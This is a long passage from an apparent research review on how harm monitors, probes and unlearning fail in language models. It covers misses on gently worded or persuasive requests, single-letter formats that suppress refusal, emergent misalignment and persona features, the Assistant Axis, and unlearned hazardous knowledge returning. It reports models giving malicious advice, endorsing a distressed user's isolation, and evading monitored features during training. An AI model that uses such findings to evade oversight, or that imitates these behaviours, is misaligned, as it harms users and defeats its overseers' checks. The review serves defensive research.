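To some extent, the guard therefore treats bluntness itself as a sign of danger, regardless of how harmful the request is. The experiment covers only one guard, and removing one harm direction may not remove all the information about harm. Karne did not run the equivalent test on Gemma or any of the internal monitors.

### Retraining a guard to ignore wording

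Training a guard on the same request in several wordings might make it rely less on bluntness. Karne tried this with Qwen3Guard, using 450 of the requests for training and the other 197 for testing. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The results depended heavily on which examples were used for training.

| Training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives, indirect harmless prompts | False positives, harmless prompts with alarming words |
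|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Even where the table mentions only harmful requests, the training data also included ordinary harmless prompts. Training on harmful requests in three wordings nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged about one in six harmless prompts with indirect wording. Its training data had contained indirect wording only in harmful requests. Also training on harmless prompts in the same three wordings removed most of these false alarms but lowered recall to 89%.

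That version still flagged 9.4% of harmless questions containing an alarming word, such as how to kill a Python process. For the last version, Karne added harmless requests of this kind in three wordings, and a penalty for moving a harmless example's score away from the original guard's score. These changes roughly halved the false alarms, and recall stayed about the same.

The gains were smaller on attacks that the guard had not trained on. Across 24 other sets of harmful requests, recall rose from 44% to 64% with the harmful rewrites alone, but only to 52% in the last version. On requests with a persuasive justification, it rose from 8% to 58% with the harmful rewrites alone, but only to 23% in the last version. The measures that reduced false alarms therefore also removed much of the improvement on persuasive requests.

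Training a guard on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones can make it miss more indirect requests. When Karne added 1,350 of these examples to the training on originally worded requests, recall on indirect requests that the model answered dropped to 4%. Many of the added examples were indirect requests on sensitive subjects, so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

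Karne retrained only text guards, and the method may not work for probes. Retraining changed how Qwen3Guard represents the requests. Before training, its internal harm reading was 0.72 standard deviations lower for answered indirect requests than for refused ones, and training on both kinds of rewrites reduced the gap to 0.12. Retraining a probe changes only the weights it applies to the protected model's existing activations. If those activations barely distinguish a gently worded harmful request from a harmless one, retraining the probe can do little to separate them.

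### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Mishra and colleagues propose another reason why monitors and refusals fail together, based on the mixture of judgment and refusal plan mentioned earlier. They write a harm monitor's score as

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

When b is large, the monitor's score mostly tracks whether the model plans to refuse. The monitor can still look accurate, because well-trained models refuse most obviously harmful requests. But any wording that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the score, and harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake raise it.

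The judgment and the plan both depend on the same request, so nobody can read a and b directly from a score. The researchers instead compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. For model A, they calculated the share of the time that a request A refused scored higher on A's monitor than one A answered. They did the same for model B, added the two shares and subtracted 1.

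Suppose both monitors gave every request the same score, based only on its content. If the requests that A refused outscored the others 70% of the time, those that B refused would do so 30% of the time, because B refused the requests that A didn't and vice versa. The result is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If each monitor's scores followed its own model's decisions, both shares could be 70%, giving 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. A result near zero therefore suggests that the score doesn't depend on the particular model's plan, but it can't rule out a plan that all the models share.

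Mishra and colleagues applied the test to Latent Guard on requests from sources they had not used to fit it. The result was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last of the fixed symbols before the reply. For comparison, the model's own probability of starting its reply with typical refusal words gave 0.45. The reading at the end of the request is therefore mostly a judgment, while the reading just before the reply contains much more of the plan. The plan begins to appear about 40–50% of the way through the model's layers.

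The researchers tested whether monitors catch more harm when read at the end of the request or just before the reply. They used 2,248 reworded requests, including harmful ones in slang or with a persuasive justification, and harmless ones that sounded alarming. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused. Across 15 models, Latent Guard caught a median of 23% of harmful requests when read at the end of the request and 44% when read just before the reply. Within a single model, the later reading's median gain over refusal was about 7 percentage points, smaller than the 12-point difference between 44% and 32%.

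The same pattern held across all 38 readers, which varied in method, training set and reading position. On the reworded requests, readers that scored 0.18 or less on the disagreement test had a median gain over refusal of at most 3 points. Readers that scored 0.25 or more gained between 4 and 10 points, and no reader scored between 0.18 and 0.25. More training on harm made some monitors worse. A linear probe just before the reply gained about 8 points over refusal when trained on 100 examples of each kind. With 2,000 of each, it fell 2.5 points behind refusal, and its score on the disagreement test halved. The additional examples seem to have moved the probe away from the refusal plan, which had given it its advantage.

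A model's plan to refuse can identify harmful requests better than its actual refusals do, because the plan varies in strength while each reply either counts as a refusal or doesn't. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the typical model refused about 320. Latent Guard's later reading missed about 20 of these and caught about 120 of the remaining 680. Many of those 120 may have been near-refusals. The study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that the study had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals in different words. The audit did not look specifically at the requests that the monitor flagged, so it can't show how many of the extra catches prevented real harm.

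Monitoring activations still helps somewhat with harmful requests that come with a persuasive justification. Models refused only 4.7% of these requests, while most activation monitors caught more, up to 26% when reading at the end of the request. But three models that the researchers examined closely each answered between 366 and 568 of the 750 requests without either of Latent Guard's readings or Llama Guard 3 flagging them.

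The explanations from Karne and from Mishra and colleagues apply to different monitors. A reading taken at the end of the request can miss a softly worded request because the result depends on the wording, and better training examples might fix that. A reading taken just before the reply can miss it because the model is already set to answer. Changing the threshold can't make this later reading an independent check, because it partly measures the model's tendency to answer.

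### Demanding a single letter as the answer

The required answer format can also prevent refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the answer options, asked Llama-3.1-8B each question ten times, and selected the questions it refused more than half the time. When they restored the options and told the model to reply with a letter, it almost never refused those questions, and it answered them correctly about as often as questions it never refused.

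The options alone don't explain this. Nearly all of Llama's refusals begin with "I". The probability that a reply would begin this way was about 0.5 when the prompt contained the question and its options but no instruction about the format. It fell to about 0.05 when the prompt also demanded a single letter, but was between 0.34 and 0.52 when the prompt instead said only that this was a multiple-choice question.

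Some of that drop occurs because an instruction to print only a letter makes every other first word less likely. The refusal direction is more informative because the researchers measured it earlier in the model, at layer 11. The cosine similarity between Llama's activations and this direction was 0.11–0.12 for the refused questions without options, and about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful ones about 0.34. In Qwen3-8B the difference was small and based on few questions.

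Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. To test this, they removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to the choice of letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of opening with "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. Refusal did not return in Qwen3-8B, or in Llama when the demand for a letter came in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

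This is good evidence that the two possible replies compete near the output, but that competition probably isn't the whole explanation. The heads are in layers 24 to 31, and the refusal direction was already weak at layer 11. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones while the model reads a prompt, so these heads can't have caused the weak signal. Something about the multiple-choice prompt apparently kept the refusal signal from building up before the model chose a letter. The researchers did not measure the harm reading separately, so it is unclear whether the model still registered the questions as hazardous.

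A single letter helps a user much less than written instructions would, so the direct danger is limited. The result matters more for testing. A high WMDP score shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, but gives little evidence about whether it would refuse to share that knowledge in an ordinary conversation. A builder who tested a monitor that depends on the refusal signal on these multiple-choice prompts would also underestimate how well the monitor works on ordinary questions.

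### Poor recognition or suppression?

A low harm reading could mean that the model failed to recognise the harm, or that it began to recognise the harm and other features then suppressed the signal. For gently worded requests, the evidence better supports poor recognition. The text guards are separate models that never receive Gemma's activations, yet they miss many of the same requests. Suppression inside Gemma could not cause the guards' misses, but a shared dependence on wording would.

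Probes can depend heavily on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on requests from the same collections as their training examples. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. On harmful requests from two other collections, the probes' accuracy ranged from 0% to 43%.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the grammar the same. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. Rephrasing them without changing their meaning reduced the share to 17% or less in the cases the researchers tested. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of harmful requests in the training data more than what makes a request harmful.

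These probes read only the model's last layer and trained on a narrow range of examples, so their failure is probably an extreme case. Karne's probes trained on 3,000 more varied prompts and flagged at least 94% of the blunt requests, which came from other collections. But a probe trained on more varied prompts doesn't necessarily use information beyond what is in the text. Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe at the end of the request and a text classifier on the same 4,000 examples. The probe caught 32% of harmful reworded requests, and the text classifier caught 33%. The classifier used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a small separate model that summarise a sentence's meaning.

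A monitor can also flag a harmless request because its subject is dangerous. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 harmful requests and 70 harmless ones about the same subjects. For a Llama model, the threshold set using broader training data blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. A harmful request could score higher than its harmless partner but lower than a harmless request about something else, so no single threshold separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. Lowering the threshold to catch softly worded requests would block more harmless ones.

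Still, the monitors respond to more than surface wording. Gemma refused 307 of the 647 indirect requests, so it often detected harm that the user had only implied. Karne's internal monitors also ranked a random indirect harmful request above a random ordinary prompt 83% to 92% of the time, which is far better than chance but too weak for a false-positive rate of 1%. In all 15 models, the probe that Mishra and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples was better than the text classifier at ranking harmful requests that included a persuasive justification. Activations therefore contain some information about harm that a simple text classifier misses, and a probe can learn to use it.

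Suppression may matter more for elaborate jailbreaks than for gentle wording. Swain and Dutta's experiments with PAIR, described earlier, are the best evidence for this, and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that effective jailbreaks lower the harm reading. However, a low reading at one point in the model fits either explanation. If suppression were responsible, the signal might rise in earlier layers and then fall. Hoffend (2025) reported such a pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, where the difference between jailbreak prompts and plain ones peaked at layer 66 of 80 and then fell by 51%. But Hoffend did not compare the jailbreak prompts with harmless prompts in the same unusual format, so the format alone might have produced the rise and fall.

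Researchers could run a better test by applying Swain and Dutta's measurements of upward and downward pushes on harm-related features to Karne's matched wordings. If softer wording mainly weakens the upward push, the model is failing to detect the harm. If the upward push stays the same and the downward push grows, other features are suppressing the harm signal.

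## Assistant features that fade after harmful training or in long conversations

A softly worded request keeps a model's refusal signal low from the start, so a monitor has no drop to detect. The features that make a model behave like a helpful assistant are easier to monitor because they are normally active whenever it replies. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice can reduce their activity, and so can a conversation that draws the model into a different role without changing its weights.

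### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect.

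Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. (This is not the Wang team that tested probes on reworded requests.) They asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, and its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety training, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so losing the ability to refuse can't be the main explanation.

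Emergent misalignment doesn't appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping the training early usually avoided it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced it in all four open models they tried, with 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. Differences in the training data may explain part of the disagreement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data, and that the length of the training answers largely explained why misaligned models had seemed to recover so quickly.

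### The persona features that rose

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's SAE features before and after the harmful training. Their SAE split the activations at the model's middle layer into 2.1 million features. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, averaged each feature's activity over the tokens, and subtracted the original average from the new one. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.

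A feature can rise without affecting the answers, so the researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features separately. They took the 40 that caused the most misalignment and adjusted the steering strength for each, allowing at most 10% of answers to become incoherent. The ten strongest count as driving features in this report, because raising any of them could cause misalignment in the original model and lowering any of them could reduce it in the misaligned models.

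The strongest of them, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that give the model a persona. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from ordinary text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also behave badly on other subjects. In support of this, steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting the bad advice in every dataset, but worse at predicting nearly all the good advice.

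The rise in this feature separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment tests still showed 0%. Misalignment became visible only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

The toxic persona feature missed some models that were fine-tuned on answers written by people. It was not very active in these models, even though the automatic grader counted some of their answers as misaligned. Those answers were milder and often close to incoherent, so they may have had a different cause.

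Other attempts to monitor a rising signal have been less accurate. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a single direction for "evil", which had a false-positive rate of 8.4% and missed about 15% to 17% of the dangerous cases. Combining seven traits gave a better balance between false positives and missed cases. A direction from one dataset may also be wrong for another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the same base model trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model more misaligned, but removing its own direction made it less misaligned.

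### The assistant features that fell

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, by Tom Dupre la Tour (December 2025), examined the other end of the same ranking, the 1,000 features whose activity had decreased most. Dupre la Tour raised each feature in the misaligned models by steering at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the model's activations. Raising several of these features restored good behaviour.

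Most of the ten best features related to answering questions or giving advice. They included features for the start of an answer in question-and-answer text, for risk assessment and for supportive advice from peers. A few were less obvious, such as one that responds to sad news.

The feature with the largest decrease was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Raising it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, while raising any of the other restoring features made the answers less coherent. In ordinary text, this feature responds to explanatory writing with a tone like ChatGPT's. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply, and no other feature in the SAE is as active there. Dupre la Tour called it the "assistant persona" feature.

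However, lowering many of the best restoring features in the original model caused little misalignment. The persona features didn't show this asymmetry.

| Features | Change in the original model | Change in misaligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Persona features that rose | Raising them causes misalignment | Lowering them restores good behaviour |
| Assistant features that fell | Lowering many of them does little | Raising them restores good behaviour |

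Dupre la Tour concluded that the persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it. This fits the earlier model of drive and protection, in which removing protection causes no misalignment if there is almost no drive towards it. The original GPT-4o apparently had little tendency to give malicious answers to these questions, so it stayed harmless even when its protection was weakened.

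Other explanations are possible. Several assistant features may do the same job, so the rest would compensate if one were lowered. The steering was also strong and did not return each feature to its earlier level. A large enough push towards a helpful tone might improve the answers even if losing that feature had not made them worse. The experiments on Gemma's default "No" avoided this problem by resetting features to their normal values. A better test would lower the assistant features in a model whose persona features had risen slightly, but not enough to cause misalignment by themselves.

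Vetter and colleagues found a similar pattern of rises and falls in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same subject, to exclude changes caused by the subject. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell. Raising the suppressed features reduced misalignment about as effectively as lowering the persona features.

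### What a monitor of rising features would catch

In emergent misalignment, features that drive harmful behaviour rise while protective ones fall, so it is not pure disinhibition. A monitor that tracks only increases can therefore detect it, as one tracking the toxic persona feature did. This pattern is also reassuring, since it suggests that losing one assistant feature rarely causes this kind of harm without some increase in the features that drive it.

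The monitor's threshold could still be too high if it was set on models with normal assistant features, because a smaller rise in the persona features might cause harm when the assistant features are weaker. Neither OpenAI study measured how large a rise causes harm at different levels of assistant-feature activity.

A builder also has to choose which features to monitor, and the largest increases are a poor guide. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature had changed and how well it steered behaviour. Even among the features they selected as likely causes, only 20% produced misalignment when raised. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried a different way of choosing them. They gave one misaligned model prompts that sometimes led to a good answer and sometimes to a bad one, then estimated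 how much each feature had contributed to the bad answer:

contribution ≈ −(change in loss per unit of activity) × (activity − average activity)

The loss is higher when the model gives an answer a lower probability. Suppose a feature's activity is 6, its average is 2, and each unit of activity lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2. Its contribution is 0.2 × (6 − 2) = 0.8. The top 100 features by contribution included more that could steer behaviour than the top 100 by increase in activity.

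The formula can also detect a missing protective feature, because it compares a feature's activity with its average rather than with zero. If a feature's activity is 1, its average is 5, and each unit of activity raises the loss on the bad answer by 0.2, its contribution is −0.2 × (1 − 5) = 0.8. However, the method needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it is more useful for choosing which features to monitor than for raising an alarm.

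### Why blocking twenty features failed

If certain features cause emergent misalignment, a developer could try to hold them steady during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice. They chose 20 features at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers, including features that rise during harmful training and features that fall. For each one, they added a penalty to the training objective. If z₀ is the feature's activity in the original model and z its activity in the model being trained, the penalties are

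max(0, z − z₀)² for a feature that tends to rise

max(0, z₀ − z)² for a feature that tends to fall

The penalty grows by 9 when a feature of the first kind rises from 2 to 5 or a feature of the second kind falls from 5 to 2, but changes in the opposite direction add nothing.

After one pass through the training data without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A very strong penalty cut this to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. A more moderate penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, while increasing incoherence by only 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned most of the narrow bad behaviour. Penalising only the rises or only the falls was less effective than penalising both, which is some evidence that the falls contribute to misalignment.

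Longer training undid much of this. After two passes with a fairly strong penalty, about 32% of answers were misaligned, although the penalty had stayed near zero. Ustaomeroglu and Qu first checked whether the layers after layer 20 had changed in a way that bypassed the restriction, but misalignment still returned when they kept those layers fixed. They then replaced the layer-20 activations for each new token with those of the original model, and misalignment dropped to zero. The harmful signal was therefore present at layer 20, probably in features other than the 20 chosen features. They searched that layer again and found other features that could steer misalignment. Blocking a set of 100 features that included some of these kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training.

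An alarm on the original 20 features would not have gone off on the training examples, even though nearly a third of the answers to the test questions were misaligned. The researchers calculated the penalty only on the financial training data, so the feature readings could have changed on the test questions. But the result shows how a model can keep the readings on a small set of features stable while its behaviour gets worse. As in training against a frozen probe, the penalty rewards the model for learning the harmful behaviour without changing the monitored features.

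Ustaomeroglu and Qu's selection of features may also have left a gap. Each feature in their main set had to cause some misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. This rule excludes features that can restore good behaviour but can't cause bad behaviour when lowered, and OpenAI describes many of the assistant features this way. The method may therefore not have stopped some of the most protective features from falling.

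Nadaf blocked a broader set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He found them by comparing the model's activations when it processed the same text as the words of a reckless speaker and as those of a cautious one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so removing the directions may have prevented misalignment partly by stopping the model from learning what the bad examples taught.

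### An axis from assistant to role-play

The assistant persona can also weaken during a conversation. To measure this in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes a model's usual character from other roles. They used the open chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. An automatic judge removed answers in which the model had not taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers for each role, and did the same for answers in which the model behaved normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

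v = average for the default assistant − average across the role-played characters

A reply's reading is its average position along this direction, so a high reading means the model is close to its default character.

This was close to the main way the roles differed. The direction that accounted for the most variation among the roles had the default assistant almost at one end, near evaluators and consultants, and ghosts, bards and other fantastical characters at the opposite end. The roles fell in nearly the same order along this direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

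When told to be an economist, Qwen normally still described itself as a language model, but after being steered along the axis away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant made the models much less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a persona, while steering away increased harmful answers only slightly. This resembles the asymmetry in the OpenAI experiments, but these jailbreaks already worked 65% to 89% of the time, so harmful answers had limited room to increase.

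The axis and OpenAI's assistant persona feature were found in different models using different methods. Both track something like the default assistant, but it is unclear whether they measure the same thing.

### Conversations that lower the reading

Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Other AI models played the users, and each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. The reading stayed in the normal range during coding and writing. In all three models, it fell much further when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model to reflect on its own awareness.

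The latest user message mattered more than any gradual loss of the assistant persona. A statistical model using only that message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reading. Requests for practical instructions, technical explanations or edits kept the reading high. Emotional disclosures and requests for a particular writer's voice lowered it.

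In one simulated conversation, a distressed user became attached to Llama and talked of withdrawing from everyone else. The reading fell slowly as the model began to describe a special relationship with the user. Eventually, the model endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind instead of recognising an emergency. A monitor for dangerous requests could easily miss this kind of failure, because the user never asks for anything resembling a weapon or a cyberattack.

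Short coding conversations may give too favourable a picture of coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 57 long coding sessions, including one with 1,242 turns, and compared 23 models on a representative session. Models commonly moved away from an assistant-like manner, but some moved much further than others. The study judged the models' answers and did not measure the Assistant Axis, so it doesn't show whether an alarm on the axis would have detected the change.

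### How well a low reading predicts harm

Lu and colleagues built two-turn conversations to test whether a low reading comes before harmful behaviour. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions. The researchers compared the reading from the first turn with the share of harmful answers in the second.

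Lower readings went with more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. Squaring these values shows that the reading accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers, which is too little to predict harm reliably. High readings were more informative than low ones, because models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, whereas models with low readings sometimes did and sometimes didn't.

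The axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual assistant character, but not whether the new character is dangerous. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet the model gave more harmful answers as a demon.

A low reading is a useful early warning because it can appear before the user asks for anything harmful, and because the normal reading is high enough for a drop to stand out.

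### Putting a floor under the reading

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent the fall, with a method called activation capping. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum. If h is the model's activations at a token, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the chosen floor, the method replaces h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose the floor is 10. If the reading h · v is 4, the minimum is −6, so the method adds 6 units along the axis to bring the reading up to 10. If the reading is 14, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would change the reading in both cases.

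The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of readings from their recorded answers, both normal and role-played. They applied it at 8 middle to late layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assigned a persona, harmful answers fell by nearly 60%. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

Capping did not reduce overall performance on four tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved the scores slightly. But the researchers compared many floors and ranges of layers on these same tests before choosing the best settings, so results on new tasks might be a little worse. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, so more than 40% remained.

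Capping also worked in the simulated conversations. When the researchers replayed the conversation in which Llama had endorsed the user's withdrawal, the capped model recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people, without refusing to discuss the subject.

The same floor would probably make a poor alarm threshold. Lu and colleagues report that it is close to the default assistant's average reading. If normal readings are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the floor. The cap does little damage by raising those readings slightly, but an alarm that flagged half of all normal replies would be useless. An alarm would need a lower threshold, and the researchers did not report a false-positive rate for one. It would also have to read the activations before the cap changes them, because the fall is not visible afterwards.

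### Harmless role-play and other limits

Many harmless uses of a chatbot lower the reading on the axis, such as asking for a bedtime story told by a pirate or a poem in an ironic voice. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found narrative features that move a model away from the assistant and towards role-played characters, even though some of these features are not active during role-play. The paper suggests that telling a story and playing a character rely partly on the same mechanism. An alarm based on the axis would therefore have trouble distinguishing ordinary fiction from a change of character that matters.

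The normal reading also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured a direction very similar to the Assistant Axis. The reading was 47.0 for languages with plenty of training text, 37.0 for an intermediate group and 20.3 for languages with little training text. A monitor that flags readings below 30 would flag a typical conversation in the last group but not in the first.

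A monitor could apply the axis to a fine-tuned model's own activations, or to the original model's activations as it reads the fine-tuned model's answers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) warns that a claim about staying near the axis must specify which of the two measurements it refers to. The distinction matters if a provider wants to use the axis to check a customer's fine-tuned model for emergent misalignment.

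Harm can also occur without a low reading on the axis. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. The reading dropped and the model gave unethical information. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the reading returned to the normal range. The user then asked about obtaining a fake passport. Qwen refused in only half of the repeated trials, and an alarm based on low readings would not have flagged the other half.

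After harmful training, a model can also keep the assistant's identity without its good behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while still identifying as aligned AI systems. This doesn't prove that the assistant features stayed active in the second group, because a model's description of itself may not match its internal features.

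Monitoring the axis will probably also miss harmful answers to mildly worded requests. Practical how-to questions keep the model close to its default character, and a harmful request can take that form. The model may then give dangerous instructions in its usual helpful tone while its reading on the axis stays normal.

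## Unlearned knowledge that comes back

Refusal training is meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous knowledge, but it leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning is further training meant to remove the knowledge, so that even a successful jailbreak couldn't extract it. In many tests, though, the knowledge has come back after very little extra training. This suggests that the unlearning had only suppressed it, and some monitors would probably raise no alert when the suppression ends.

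### Scrambling activations on dangerous topics

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge and a method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Newer methods have overtaken RMU, but researchers still commonly use it for comparison. Li and colleagues mainly had in mind companies that keep their models' weights private, which could apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes a model and just before deploying it.

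RMU needs a collection of dangerous text and a collection of ordinary text. Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages about hacking for the first, and Wikipedia articles for the second. Before training, they chose a random direction u of length 1, which then stayed fixed. Let a be the original model's activations for a token at one fairly early layer, and a′ the activations of the model in training. The training objective has two parts:

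forget loss = average of |a′ − c·u|² over the dangerous text

retain loss = average of |a′ − a|² over the ordinary text

Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. The number c sets how large the scrambled activations should be, and α sets how heavily training penalises changes on ordinary text.

Suppose each token had only two activations, u were (0.6, 0.8) and c were 10. The target for dangerous text would then be (6, 8). If a token in a virology paper starts at (2, 1), its forget loss is (2 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 65, and this falls to zero as the activations approach the target. A token in an article about cooking may also start at (2, 1), but moving it to (3, 1) adds α to the total loss. Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for the chat model Zephyr-7B, so even small changes to the activations on ordinary text increased the loss sharply. Later layers can make little use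 of the large random activations, and the model tends to answer dangerous questions with gibberish.

The table shows scores before and after RMU. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge. Both tests offer four options per question, so guessing gives 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, then 31.2% | 44.0%, then 28.2% | 58.1%, then 57.1% |
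| Yi-34B | 75.3%, then 30.7% | 49.7%, then 29.0% | 72.6%, then 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, then 34.0% | 52.0%, then 30.8% | 68.2%, then 67.1% |

The MMLU average dropped only slightly, but the damage was greater in subjects close to the dangerous ones. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the same as guessing, while its score on college biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%.

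### Evidence that the knowledge is still there

Li and colleagues also trained probes to pick the right answer to WMDP questions from the unlearned models' activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, which the researchers took as a sign that RMU does more than hide information. But they reported that further training on hacking-related text restored a model's cybersecurity score. Because RMU changes only three layers, they conceded that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

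Restoring a score by training on the same subject is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the training might teach the subject again. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, avoided this problem by training on text that had little or nothing to do with the test questions. Very brief training brought back most of the biology score that RMU had removed. It also undid another unlearning method and ordinary refusal training, though the RMU model recovered most completely. Shared syntax drives such recoveries, according to the title of *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), so harmless text can bring knowledge back because its sentences have a similar structure.

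Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning, they retrained a model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on these held-out facts returned to at least 88% of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 64%, a model that had lost every fact would still score 25% by guessing, or 39% of the original score. A recovery of 88% would mean a score of about 56%, still far above guessing.

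By contrast, when the researchers taught a model invented birthdays shortly before unlearning them, recovery was below 35% with two of the three methods, though still high with RMU. Tests that unlearn newly taught, made-up facts may therefore make a method look more thorough than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) studied a Zephyr model that had been unlearned with RMU. They found that its activations on dangerous questions suddenly became much larger at the layer RMU had targeted, and they called the added signal "junk". When they removed it, the model wrote coherent answers again and its activations looked much more like the original model's. The model also regained most of its lost biology score and nearly half of its lost cybersecurity score.

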